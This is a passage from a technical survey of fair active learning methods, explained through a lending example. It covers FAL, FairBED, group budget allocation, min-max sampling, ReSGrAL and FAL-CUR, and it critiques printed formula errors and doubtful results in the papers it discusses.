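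Suppose the demographic parity gap is now 20 percentage points, and the model estimates a 70% chance that a borrower repaid. Retraining with the borrower's label would bring the gap to 14 points if the borrower repaid and 24 if not. The expected gap is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 24 = 17 points, so querying this label would reduce the gap by an expected 3 points.

The user can choose any measure of unfairness. The default is the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which is zero when predictions don't depend on the group. Like the demographic parity gap, it doesn't require true labels, so the algorithm can compute it on the whole pool. The algorithm always uses the original pool, because the people left unlabeled after some queries no longer represent the population.

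Equal opportunity is harder to include because measuring it requires true outcomes. FAL can include it only if the lender first labels a random subset of the pool. If the lender used 100 of its 500 checks for this, it might find 25 repayers in each group. With true recognition rates of 80% in both groups, the measured gap would have a standard error of 11 points, and the algorithm would be choosing labels largely to fit those 50 people.

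### Weighing fairness against uncertainty

The basic version of FAL adds the two goals with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha H_i+(1-\alpha)\big(F(C)-E[F_i]\big),$$

where H is the entropy of the borrower's predicted label and C is the current model. The algorithm first rescales both terms to run from 0 to 1. Here are two borrowers after rescaling:

| | Entropy | Fairness gain | Score at α = 0.6 | Score at α = 0.9 |
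|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Borrower 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The lender queries borrower 2 at α = 0.6 and borrower 1 at α = 0.9. The choice switches at α = 0.7.

Rescaling makes α hard to interpret. The query with the best expected effect on fairness always scores 1, whether the expected gain is 5 percentage points or 0.05, and even if every possible query is expected to make the model less fair. The same α can therefore improve fairness a lot in one round and hardly at all in the next.

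The lender also can't tune α in the usual way, because comparing several values would use up the labels it is trying to save. Anahideh and colleagues suggest lowering α over time. In their experiments, it starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 at regular intervals. With a budget of 200, each interval is 18 queries, so the first 18 are chosen for accuracy alone and roughly the last 20 for fairness alone.

### Poor probabilities at the start

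α starts high because expected unfairness depends on the model's own probabilities, which are least reliable when there are few labels. In the earlier example, the query reduces the gap on average only if the borrower's chance of having repaid is above 40%. If the model estimates this chance at 70% but it is really 30%, the query appears to reduce the expected gap from 20 points to 17, but would actually increase it to 21 on average.

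These errors are probably largest for the group the method is meant to help, since a seed set of six people may include only one or two of its members. Anahideh and colleagues warn that bad estimates can lead the algorithm to choose samples whose labels improve neither fairness nor accuracy. The next model's estimates are then no better for choosing which sample to label.

The second version, *FAL Nested*, is meant to keep the model accurate throughout. It first picks the ℓ borrowers with the highest entropy, then queries the one with the lowest expected unfairness. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the model is about equally uncertain about many people, as it was in COMPAS, the arrest records from Broward County. Otherwise, the ℓth borrower may have much lower entropy than the first. To avoid this, the lender could consider everyone whose entropy is within, say, 0.001 of the maximum.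 If the maximum is 1 bit, that means people with predicted probabilities between about 48% and 52%.

Nested selection still depends on the model's predicted probabilities, even when they are poor. Everyone on its shortlist has a predicted chance of repaying near 50%, so it weights the two possible labels almost equally when calculating expected unfairness. If some of these people actually have a 20% chance of repaying, the result is still wrong for them.

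With 3,525 people in the COMPAS pool and two possible labels each, the basic version needs about 7,050 model fits per query. Scoring only the 64 most uncertain people reduces this to 128. Over 200 queries, the totals are nearly 1.4 million and 25,600. For the loan consultancy, with 9,950 borrowers left after the seed set, the basic version would need 19,900 fits per query.

### Duplicating the labels that help

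The labels that would make a model fairer are often ones to which it assigns a low probability. If the model approves too few people in group B, the most useful example is a member of that group who repaid although the model predicted default. Expected unfairness weights each possible label by its predicted probability, so it gives this outcome little weight.

A third version, *FAL Nested-Append*, gives extra weight to labels that reduce unfairness. Once the lender knows a borrower's true label, it retrains the model and measures unfairness again. If unfairness has fallen, it adds a second copy of that borrower's record to the training data.

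The printed condition for adding the copy has its sign reversed. It tells the user to duplicate the borrower if

$$F(C_t)-F(C_{t-1})>0,$$

where C with subscript t is the model after the new label and C with subscript t−1 is the one before it. Since F measures unfairness, this condition holds when the model has become *less* fair. If the gap fell from 20 points to 17, the difference would be −3 and the helpful label would not be copied. If it rose to 24, the harmful label would be. The accompanying text says that the algorithm copies labels that reduce unfairness, so the condition should be

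$$F(C_{t-1})-F(C_t)>0.$$

The error appears in both the 2021 paper and the pseudocode of the 2022 journal version. The experiments presumably used the correct condition, since this version of the method produced especially fair models, but anyone implementing it from the paper should reverse the printed condition.

Duplication uses none of the labelling budget and has the same effect as giving the borrower twice the weight in training. But because a repayment that narrows the gap counts twice while a default that widens it counts once, the training data no longer reflect how often people repay. This may make the model's probabilities less accurate, and the algorithm uses them to choose the next query.

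### A shortcut for linear models

For a linear model, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, Anahideh and colleagues avoid retraining for each possible label. They use the fact that the covariance between a person's group s and their score ŷ is a sum over features:

$$\text{cov}(s,\hat y)=\sum_j \theta_j\,\text{cov}(s,x_j),$$

where θ is the weight of a feature. A feature contributes to the disparity if it has a large weight and differs between groups. It usually gets a large weight because it goes together with the outcome in the labelled data. The shortcut therefore looks for people whose labels would weaken that link, and gives priority to the features that contribute most to the disparity.

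Suppose the lender has labelled ten borrowers, five of whom repaid. Their standardised incomes average zero and have a covariance of 0.40 with repayment. The next candidate has a standardised income of 2. The covariance would rise to 0.45 if this person repaid and fall to 0.28 if they defaulted. At even odds, the expected value is 0.36, so the query would probably weaken the link. If the model gives the person an 80% chance of repaying, the expected value is 0.41 and the query looks unhelpful. The calculation needs only a few running totals but depends on the same early probabilities as the full method.

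The shortcut was orders of magnitude faster in the experiments but less effective at reducing unfairness. One reason may be that it ignores the direction of each feature's contribution. If income adds 0.6 to the covariance and job tenure subtracts 0.1, the total is 0.5. Removing tenure's contribution would raise the total to 0.6, yet the shortcut counts this as an improvement. Even when the covariance is zero, meaning the groups have the same average score, their approval rates can differ if one group's scores are more spread out.

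### Results on COMPAS and Adult

Anahideh and colleagues tested FAL with logistic regression models on 5,875 Black and white defendants from COMPAS and 45,222 people from Adult, the census data set. On COMPAS, the models predicted violent reoffending within two years, and race was the sensitive attribute. On Adult, they predicted income above $50,000, and sex was the sensitive attribute. In each of 30 random splits, 60% of the people formed the pool and 40% the test set. The algorithm started from six labels and had a labeling budget of 200.

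The four baselines used either random selection or entropy sampling, each with an ordinary model and with one trained under a fairness constraint. All four were about equally unfair. FAL with α = 0.6 was considerably fairer and had comparable accuracy. Nested selection from the 64 most uncertain people was fairer and more accurate still, and duplication reduced unfairness further. FAL was also fairer than ordinary active learning as measured by equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups.

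Surprisingly, the fairness constraint didn't help the baselines. This is likely because it applied only to the labelled people, at most about 200 of them, while FAL measured unfairness on the entire pool. A baseline that enforced fairness on the pool would have been a tougher test.

The experiments also don't show how much of the gain from duplication depends on active learning. A lender could label people at random and copy those whose labels reduce unfairness, but none of the baselines did this. According to the 2021 paper, the duplicating version performed best across the experiments. The 2022 paper claims only that the duplicating version did better on average, with a small loss of accuracy. FAL also did poorly in a later comparison, described in the section on selecting by group and outcome together.

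### Disagreement between group models

D-FA2L accounts for fairness by training a separate model for each group and requesting labels for people on whom the models disagree. If one model would approve a borrower and the other would refuse them, the outcome depends on which group's history the lender uses. The score includes neither a fairness measure nor an estimate of how a new label would change one.

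This can catch some of the confident errors that uncertainty sampling misses. In the following example, most of the labelled borrowers belong to group A, so a single model trained on everyone mostly reflects that group:

| | Repayment chance, single model | Group A's model | Group B's model | Entropy of single model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 points |
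| Borrower 2 | 15% | 10% | 80% | 0.61 | 70 points |

Uncertainty sampling would query borrower 1, while D-FA2L would query borrower 2. Borrower 2 might be one of group B's non-graduates, whom uncertainty sampling missed because of the misleading shortcut. Group B's model can reveal the error only if the seed set contains a few such people.

Splitting the data is a problem when labels are scarce. A model trained on only three members of group B would often disagree with group A's model simply because it was inaccurate. The lender might then use many of its labels on disagreements unrelated to how the groups differ. Drawing the seed set within each group helps here, as it does with calibration.

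### Learning how to select

*Promoting Fairness in Learned Models by Learning to Active Learn* (Sharaf, Daumé and Ni, 2022) presents PANDA, a method that learns a policy for selecting samples instead of specifying a score. The policy is trained to make the resulting classifier as accurate as possible while keeping the disparity between groups within a limit.

*Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) explains that PANDA's training has two levels. The inner level trains a classifier on a subset of labelled data, and the outer level adjusts the selection policy according to how accurate and fair that classifier is. A lender could train the policy this way on old loans with known outcomes before using it to choose new checks.

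A learned policy could in principle discover which labels help without a formula like FAL's, but it needs labelled examples to train on, and the loan consultancy has none. Anahideh and colleagues note that PANDA starts from existing labelled data and seeks to reduce disparity by adding more, whereas FAL starts with almost none. *FairBED* adds that PANDA needs a validation set with known groups on top of the labelling budget. Training can also fail to converge, as PANDA's did on one of the data sets in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*.

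### Uncertainty after a fairness correction

In *Fair active learning: Solving the labeling problem in insurance*, Elie, Hillairet and colleagues keep the usual uncertainty score but change the predictions that go into it. After each round of training, they correct the model's scores so that its predictions satisfy demographic parity on the unlabelled pool. They then request labels for the people whose outcomes the corrected model is least certain about.

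For a yes/no outcome, the correction amounts to a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the ordinary model predicts "yes" above 50% for everyone, and the groups are the same size. The corrected model might require 60% for men and 40% for women. The ordinary model is least certain about a man with a predicted chance of 50%, but the corrected model predicts "no" for him fairly confidently. It is least certain about men near 60% and women near 40%, so these are the people to query. If the groups differ in size, the correction moves the smaller group's threshold further. With a 90/10 split, a 2-point shift for the larger group comes with an 18-point shift for the smaller one.

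This avoids FAL's repeated retraining and doesn't require guessing how each label would affect fairness. It also works with any model that gives probabilities and with several other query scores. But its connection to fairness is indirect, since the score doesn't measure whether labeling a sample near a corrected threshold will make the next model fairer.

Elie and colleagues first tried it on 2,000 synthetic points in two classes. They assigned 90% of the first class to one group and 90% of the second to the other. Their unfairness measure compares the groups' shares of the correct predictions within each class.

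| Selection | Final model | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 86.6% | 0.77 |
| Entropy | Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.95 |
| Entropy of corrected model | Ordinary | 81.5% | 0.60 |
| Entropy of corrected model | Corrected | 62.2% | 0.09 |

The example is extreme, so the entropy result is less alarming than it seems. A rule that predicted the class from the group alone would be 90% accurate and have an unfairness of 1, and entropy sampling may have led the model close to that rule. Even a perfect classifier would have an unfairness of 0.8. A model can get below this only by making mistakes, which explains why the fairer models are so much less accurate.

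The test on real data was less extreme. It used about 30,000 French car insurance policies from 2004, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The model predicted whether the policyholder had a garage, which an insurer might otherwise have to check in street photographs. Each round added 100 labels, and Elie and colleagues averaged the results over 15 starting sets. Ordinary entropy sampling led to predictions about as unfair as those from random selection. Selecting samples with the corrected model led to fairer predictions than either method, and still better ones than random selection.

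The fairness advantage disappears once the lender has labelled the entire pool, because every selection method then leaves it with the same training data and therefore the same ordinary model. Fair selection makes the model fairer only while it leaves out some of the people whose labels would make the model less fair. Elie and colleagues recommend stopping when unfairness no longer falls.

For choosing a method, it matters more that the corrected model had almost no demographic parity gap even when the samples to label were chosen at random. Demographic parity concerns only predictions, so a lender can enforce it on the unlabelled pool after training. Choosing which samples to label for the same purpose makes sense mainly if the lender can't apply such a correction, for instance because the law forbids separate thresholds for men and women. EU insurers aren't allowed to use gender to set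 premiums, which could make the correction hard for them to use. Fair selection could then still improve the ordinary model.

### Penalising information about the group

*FairBED* treats fairness as a property of the collected data rather than of a particular model. It describes a hypothetical fair world in which a person's outcome is unrelated to their group once their other features are known. The method aims to collect labels that are informative about outcomes but provide little evidence against such a world.

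Labels can be undesirable in this sense if they provide either of two kinds of information. *Leakage* helps to predict a new person's group from their features. *Coupling* makes a person's group useful for predicting their outcome, even when their features are known.

Leakage and coupling can each occur without the other. Leakage occurs alone if postcodes differ between groups but repayment depends only on income, because the data can then reveal a borrower's group, but knowing the group doesn't help predict repayment. Coupling occurs alone if both groups have the same distribution of incomes, but high earners repay and low earners default in group A, while the reverse happens in group B. Income then doesn't reveal a borrower's group, but whether a given income predicts repayment or default depends on the group.

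The score of a candidate x is

$$R(x)=\text{information about future outcomes}-\beta\times\text{penalty},$$

where the first term is the expected information that the candidate's label gives about the outcomes of other people. The penalty can be the expected leakage, the expected increase in coupling, or the sum of the two. A higher β puts more weight on fairness.

The algorithm has to predict outcome and group jointly to measure coupling. Two separate models would always give a coupling of zero, however strongly the group affected outcomes. *FairBED* therefore uses one random forest to predict the four combinations of outcome and group. It computes the scores from the predictions of the forest's individual trees, so unlike FAL, it doesn't retrain the model for every possible label.

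FAL and the insurance method need everyone's group in advance, while *FairBED* gets a person's group only when it gets their label, as in a survey that asks for demographic details along with the answers. *FairBED* therefore can't directly control how many people it queries from each group, unlike methods that fix group shares, and could in principle query only one group. This wasn't a serious problem on student graduation data, where the share of men among the queried students stayed between 32% and 40%, compared with 35% under random selection.

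The most useful test for lending had models predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The pool contained 6,026 people and the test set contained 4,932. The table gives the results with 400 labels, averaged over 24 random seeds.

| Selection | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Sensitivity to sex | Accuracy of guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 0.244 | 0.059 | 75.4% |
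| Entropy | 84.1% | 0.181 | 0.086 | 75.5% |
| Information about outcomes only | 83.8% | 0.238 | 0.073 | 75.8% |
| Coupling penalty, β = 1 | 80.1% | 0.230 | 0.042 | 71.9% |
| Coupling penalty, β = 10 | 74.1% | 0.171 | 0.033 | 68.0% |
| Leakage penalty, β = 1 | 80.8% | 0.218 | 0.061 | 70.6% |
| Leakage penalty, β = 10 | 79.6% | 0.179 | 0.055 | 66.3% |
| Both penalties, β = 1 | 75.6% | 0.178 | 0.030 | 65.5% |
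| Both penalties, β = 10 | 66.6% | 0.116 | 0.025 | 62.0% |

Penalising coupling reduced the models' sensitivity to sex, and penalising leakage made it harder to guess a person's sex from their features. Accuracy also fell, so a better comparison is with smaller random samples that give the same accuracy. Compared with those, the coupling penalty still reduced sensitivity to sex by up to 26% on the census data.

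For a lender who cares about demographic parity, however, plain entropy sampling was a better choice than the strong leakage penalty. Its gap was almost the same (0.181 versus 0.179), and it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. *FairBED* doesn't aim for demographic parity, so this doesn't mean it failed at its own goal. The gap was smallest with both penalties at β = 10, but the model was then right only two thirds of the time, on data where guessing would be right half the time.

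### How a smaller gap can go with greater sensitivity

Compared with random selection, entropy sampling reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.244 to 0.181 but raised sensitivity to sex from 0.059 to 0.086. Both differences are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The two results are compatible because the measures use different models and make different comparisons.

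The parity gap is the difference between the average predictions for men and women from a model that doesn't use sex as a feature. The two groups may differ in hours worked, occupation and so on. Sensitivity is calculated using a second model, trained on the same people but with sex as an extra feature. It measures how far each person's prediction moves when only their recorded sex is changed.

In this invented example, three quarters of men and one quarter of women work full time, and working hours are the only other feature. The figures are the chances of a high income predicted from two sets of labels.

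| | Labels 1 | Labels 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without sex** | | |
| Full-time worker | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Part-time worker | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average for men | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Average for women | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| **Model with sex** | | |
| Full-time man, full-time woman | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Part-time man, part-time woman | 0.30, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.30 |
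| Sensitivity to sex | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The second set of labels shrinks the gap between the averages because it makes working hours look less important. But it also doubles the sensitivity, because sex looks more important among people who work the same number of hours.

The example also shows a weakness in *FairBED*'s measure of the parity gap, which compares average probabilities rather than decisions. If a lender approved everyone with a probability above 0.5, either set of labels would lead it to approve all full-time workers and refuse all part-time workers. It would approve 75% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 50 points. Entropy sampling selects people whose outcomes are hard to predict, which may well pull a model's probabilities towards 0.5. Some of the improvement on the census data could therefore leave decisions unchanged, which is another reason to test at the actual approval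 threshold.

On the two other data sets, entropy sampling also had a smaller gap than random selection, by 0.058 for student graduation and 0.039 for a synthetic population, but its sensitivity was about the same. The increase in sensitivity may therefore be specific to the census data, while the smaller gap seems more general.

The measure that matters depends on how the labels will be used. If the lender trains one model without sex as a feature and then discards the data, sensitivity describes a model it will never use. If others may reuse the data, low sensitivity gives them less reason to treat men and women differently when their other features are the same. On the synthetic population, the coupling penalty reduced sensitivity by 43% to 57% in three types of model, two of which were not used to choose which samples to label.

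Low sensitivity does not protect against features that stand in for the group. The experiments treated every feature as a legitimate basis for prediction, so a postcode that largely reveals a person's ethnicity would have counted as acceptable. A lender can leave such features out of the model that scores the candidates, but must identify them first. Labels chosen to contain little coupling are also poorly suited to testing whether a person's group affects their outcome, so a lender who wants to investigate that later should choose some samples to label at random.

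## Setting each group's share of the labelling budget

A lender can avoid comparing uncertainty across groups by choosing in two steps. It first picks a group for the next query, then queries the person in that group the model is least certain about. The uncertainty score only has to rank people within a group, so overestimating uncertainty in one group doesn't reduce the number of queries another receives. This rule sets each group's share directly, whereas calibrating intervals by group changes the shares as a side effect.

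The loan consultancy has 450 checks left after its seed set. If group B makes up 6% of the pool, it gets 27 checks under population shares and 225 under equal shares. The lender could also give more checks to whichever group is harder to predict. The number of extra checks depends on what the lender wants to minimise.

### Splitting 100 labels between two averages

The arithmetic is simplest when the lender only wants to estimate the average amount repaid in each group. Suppose repayments have a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 20 in group B, and the lender can buy 100 labels. With n random labels from a group with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimated average is σ²/n.

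| Rule | Labels for A and B | Variance for A | Variance for B | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares, B is 6% | 94 and 6 | 1.1 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal shares | 50 and 50 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Smallest sum | 33 and 67 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Smallest worst case | 20 and 80 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

If a group has standard deviation σ and n labels, the variance of its estimate is σ²/n, and one more label reduces that variance by about σ²/n². The sum of the two groups' variances is smallest when one more label would reduce either variance by the same amount, which makes n proportional to σ. The larger of the two variances is as small as possible when they are equal, which makes n proportional to σ². Group B's standard deviation is twice group A's, so group B gets twice as many labels if the aim is to minimize the sum, and four times as many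 if the aim is to minimize the larger variance.

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, cover both aims with one formula. For a budget of T labels, group g should get

$$n_g=T\,\frac{\sigma_g^{2p/(p+1)}}{\sum_h \sigma_h^{2p/(p+1)}},$$

where p controls how much the largest variance counts. Setting p = 1 minimises the sum, and letting p go to infinity minimises the worst case. An intermediate value of p = 2 gives a split of 28 and 72.

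When the price of a label differs between groups, total variance for a fixed budget is smallest if each group's n is proportional to its σ divided by the square root of its price. If σ is twice as large in group B as in group A, but a check costs four times as much there, the lender should buy the same number of checks in each group.

### Learning the standard deviations along the way

The lender won't know the standard deviations in advance. Aznag and colleagues' algorithm, Variance-UCB, estimates them from the labels it has and adds a safety margin that shrinks as labels arrive. For normally distributed outcomes, the inflated estimate is

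$$\text{UCB}_g=\hat\sigma_g\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{3\log T}{n_g}}+\frac{3\log T}{n_g}\right).$$

If the aim is to minimise the largest error in any group, the next label goes to the group with the highest UCB²/n, where UCB is an upper confidence bound on the standard deviation of the group's labels and n is the number of labels it has so far. Using the upper bound instead of the estimate itself protects a group whose first few labels happened to be similar. Its estimated standard deviation would be too low, and the group could then receive too few labels to correct it.

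With 100 labels, the margins are still large. Even if the estimates were exactly 10 and 20 throughout, the algorithm would give group A about 30 labels and group B about 70. The larger variance would be 5.7, compared with 5 for the ideal split and 8 for equal shares.

Aznag and colleagues prove that, with G groups and T labels, the largest variance exceeds the ideal by a fraction of at most about 2√3·√(G log T / T). For two groups and 100 labels, this bound is 105%. Splitting the labels equally never makes the largest variance more than 100% above the ideal, so the guarantee is no use at this size. The paper also lists 960 labels as enough to come within 10% of the ideal with three groups. This must be a mistake, because the bound at 960 labels is 51%, and the paper's formula for the number of labels gives about 29,500.

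### Why a classifier needs different shares

When the lender estimates averages, a label from group A gives no information about group B, and any split works if the budget is large enough, but neither is true when it trains a single classifier on both groups.

*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features and a straight decision boundary. The centres of the two classes are twice as far apart in the easier group, and the best boundaries for the two groups are at right angles. The groups could reach 99.8% and 92% accuracy with separate boundaries, but with a shared one the lower accuracy can't exceed 90%. Shekhar and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 1,001 mixtures of the groups, and the worst-served group did best when the easier group made up about 23% of the training data. More labels would not remove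 the conflict, because the groups' shares of the data determine how the shared boundary compromises between them.

Error also falls at different speeds in different problems. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, build on earlier work on learning curves, including *Representation Matters* (2021), which treats the make-up of the training set as part of designing a model. They assume that a group's expected error is

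$$c_g\,n_g^{-r}+\text{terms that do not depend on the shares},$$

where c is the difficulty of learning the group and r is the speed at which its own labels reduce its error. To minimise average error over the population, n should be proportional to (γc)^{1/(r+1)}, where γ is the group's share of the population. With r = 1, groups of equal size and c equal to σ², this reproduces the split of 33 and 67.

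If group B makes up 6% of borrowers and is no harder than group A, the formula gives it 20% of the labels at r = 1 and 14% at r = 0.5. Even a lender that cares only about average accuracy should therefore give group B more than 6% of the labels, because the first labels from a group help the most. A lender that wants to minimise the worst group's error should instead make n proportional to c^{1/r}. If group B is four times as hard, it then needs 80% of the labels at r = 1 and 94% at r = 0.5. The lender would need to know r to choose between these shares, and 500 labels are hardly enough to estimate it.

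Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, set each group's share using the price of a label and the group's learning curve, which they estimate as they collect data. This adaptive strategy outperformed both equal shares and shares proportional to population.

Extra labels don't always help the group they come from. In the brain-scan study, for example, doubling the number of scans from Group 1 hardly raised that group's score. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that the groups' shares are crucial in some data sets and irrelevant in others, and that how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation predicts which.

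### Sampling from the worst-served group

A lender can skip the learning curves and give the next label to whichever group the current model serves worst. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, do this as follows:

1. Measure the model's loss in each group on a fixed comparison set of labelled examples.
2. Draw a random labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
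3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that example better.
4. Repeat, then return the average of all the models along the way.

The aim is *min-max fairness*, which means making the highest group loss as low as possible. After T steps, the expected loss of the worst-served group satisfies

$$\text{worst loss}\le\text{lowest possible worst loss}+\frac{WL}{\sqrt T}+2R.$$

W is the farthest the model's parameters can move from their starting values, and L is the steepest slope of any group's average loss. R is an upper limit on the error in measuring group losses on the comparison set. Taking four times as many steps halves the middle term but doesn't reduce R, which depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison examples. The proof requires a convex loss, one whose local minima are all global minima, so it applies to logistic regression but not neural networks.

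Abernethy and colleagues' experiments tested training more than labelling. The largest used 101,766 hospital records to predict readmission, with age groups as the sensitive attribute. The method reduced test errors for the two oldest groups compared with ordinary training, but the researchers set aside a third of the records, about 34,000 labels, to find the worst-served group. On two smaller data sets, the worst group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose. The researchers used the same people for training, comparison and reporting on these two data sets, so the results don't show how the models would treat new people.

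Shekhar and colleagues collect the comparison set during labelling. In each round they draw two random people from the chosen group, one to train the model and one to measure its loss. In the practical version of their algorithm, they choose the group with the highest

$$\text{measured loss}+\frac{c_0}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where the second term favours groups with few labels. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of 100 comparison borrowers in group A and 4 of 25 in group B. At c₀ = 0.5, the scores are 0.25 and 0.26, so group B gets the next labels even though its measured error is lower. At c₀ = 0.1, they are 0.21 and 0.18, and group A gets them. In their simulations, a version without this term often settled on the wrong mixture of groups.

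For the full version of the algorithm, Shekhar and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the best any mixture can achieve. The gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels, a rate no algorithm can beat in general. The proof assumes that giving a group a larger share of the labels always reduces its loss, and that the best model for any one group does worse on every other group. Abernethy and colleagues object that the second assumption often fails in practice, and Shekhar and colleagues concede that it may fail when one group is much easier than another.

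How much adaptive sampling helps depends on which group has the lowest accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from photographs of faces from five ethnic groups. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14% of the data, and adaptive sampling clearly beat both equal and population shares. On the Adult census data, accuracy was lowest for white men, who made up 63% of the sample. Population shares therefore did about as well as adaptive sampling, and equal shares did worse when there were few labels.

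Neither guarantee covers the two-step rule, because both methods draw a random member of the chosen group instead of an uncertain one. Querying uncertain members may train the model faster, but the lender still needs labels from randomly chosen members to measure each group's loss. If it has only a few of these labels, it can easily pick the wrong group, and the same shortage also affects the final audit.

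### When the worst-served group cannot improve

If a group has noisy outcomes, its loss may stay the highest however many labels it gets. A worst-group rule would then use nearly the whole budget on that group. This happened on the Adult dataset, where a logistic regression can reach only about 80.5% accuracy for white men. The adaptive algorithms kept sampling this group, although the other groups could still have improved.

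Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population. If the lender did this for 40% of its 450 queries, the worst-served group would receive about 270 queries plus its population share of the other 180. The percentage balances worst-group performance against average performance, but the lender has to choose it without knowing whether performance on the worst-served group can improve.

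Shekhar and colleagues instead measure whether each group's accuracy is improving. They compare every pair of rounds, adding 1 if the group's accuracy was higher in the later round and subtracting 1 if it was lower. Accuracies of 70%, 72%, 71% and 74% give a total of 4 out of a possible 6. The total should stay near zero for a group that has stopped improving. They standardise the total and add it to the group's score, so that labels go to groups whose accuracy is still rising.

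They tested this on simulated data in which accuracy soon levelled off at a low level for one group and kept rising for the other. The worst-served group did about as well as before, and average accuracy in the other group was 4 percentage points higher. A lender would have trouble detecting such a trend, because with 25 comparison borrowers, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 8 points, so a rise of 4 points could easily be chance. Capping any group's share in advance is cruder but doesn't depend on these estimates.

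### Equal shares within occupations

Giving each group an equal share of the budget requires no estimate of difficulty. ReSGrAL, which van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno designed for public organisations, runs active learning separately in each subgroup and labels one person from each per round. It can use subgroups that are related to the sensitive attribute instead of the attribute itself. In their experiment on the Adult dataset, the sensitive attribute was gender and the subgroups were 13 occupations, each of which received a thirteenth of the labels regardless of its size.

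In experiments with random forests on 30 random splits of the data, ordinary uncertainty sampling increased the demographic parity gap faster than it improved accuracy. Applying it within occupations gave similar accuracy with a smaller gap. After 200 labels, the gap for this within-occupation method was about 0.175, compared with 0.275 for a rule that queried the most typical people in the whole pool.

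The smaller gap may partly reflect slower learning. About three quarters of people in the Adult dataset have low incomes, and a model that predicts a low income for everyone has no demographic parity gap. The gap grows as a model learns to recognise high earners, who are more often men. Van Liebergen and colleagues expected their method to slow changes in both accuracy and unfairness. Recording the rate of positive predictions would help show whether a model is fairer or just predicts high incomes less often.

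The finding about ordinary uncertainty sampling also conflicts with *FairBED*'s result on census data. Both could be correct, because van Liebergen and colleagues compared positive predictions instead of average probabilities.

A second version, Fair ReSGrAL, sets a limit on the gap within each occupation. It queries uncertain people until an occupation exceeds the limit, then queries people in that occupation whose labels should reduce the gap. With a limit of 0.3, this helped in some of the occupations with large gaps, but overall accuracy and unfairness were about the same as for the simpler version. Fair ReSGrAL took 20 seconds to run, compared with 2,000 for FAL, which retrains a model for every possible label. Van Liebergen and colleagues could run FAL on only a fifth of the data, so they couldn't compare the two methods' fairness properly.

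### Balanced clusters

FAL-CUR, by Fajri, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *FAL-CUR*, balances groups within clusters of similar people:

1. Train a model on the labelled data and find the people in the pool about whom it is uncertain.
2. Sort these people into clusters. The algorithm penalises a cluster if its group proportions differ from those of the whole data set.
3. Rank the clusters by how closely their proportions match.
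4. Within each cluster, score people by a mixture of uncertainty and *representativeness*, which means similarity to the rest of the cluster.
5. Take the highest-scoring person from each cluster in turn, then the second highest, until the batch is full.

Clusters are balanced here if they match the group proportions of the full dataset, so if group B makes up 6% of the data, the algorithm aims for 6% in every cluster. The last step ignores group membership, so every sample it selects could come from group A. FAL-CUR therefore spreads queries over different kinds of people but doesn't guarantee any group a share of the budget.

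The printed score needs correcting before anyone uses it. With Rep for representativeness and H for entropy, it reads

$$\beta\,\text{Rep}(x)+(\beta-1)\,H(x).$$

For any β below 1, the second term is negative, so the formula favours people the model is certain about. Fajri and colleagues also define Rep as a sum of distances, which is largest for unusual people. Their text describes the opposite in both cases. A formula that matched the text would use 1 − β and a measure of similarity.

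Fajri and colleagues tested FAL-CUR on Adult, COMPAS, a set of 5,000 loans and records of 21,562 students. They started with labels for 10% of the data, queried in batches of 180 and averaged the results over ten runs. Compared with FAL, FAL-CUR reduced the equalised odds gap, which averages the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, by 15% to 20% on each data set. On COMPAS, FAL-CUR's accuracy was 0.02 lower than entropy sampling's. Replacing the balanced clusters with ordinary ones raised accuracy but made the model less fair. The tests did not include a comparison with random selection.

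Some of the COMPAS figures can't be right. At the recommended β of 0.6, the FAL-CUR paper reports a G-mean of 0.96. The G-mean is the square root of the true positive rate times the true negative rate, so at most about 8% of actual negatives could be false positives. But the paper also reports gaps of 0.04 in true positive rates and 0.36 in equalised odds, which imply that the groups' false positive rates differ by at least 68 points. That is impossible for two large groups when the overall false positive rate is so low. A G-mean of 0.96 is also suspicious for predicting rearrest, since no method in the comparison below exceeded 67% accuracy on COMPAS. Until someone repeats the experiment, the COMPAS result is weak evidence that FAL-CUR improves fairness.

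### Guaranteeing each group a quarter of the queries

*Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* presents FARE, which reserves half of its queries for equal sampling of two groups. The other half go to people whose labels should improve accuracy. The user sets a tolerance for unfairness, such as an equal opportunity gap of 10 points, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Label a random batch.
2. Make ten copies of the labelled data and flip each label with a probability of 10%.
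3. Train a classifier on each copy under a fairness constraint.
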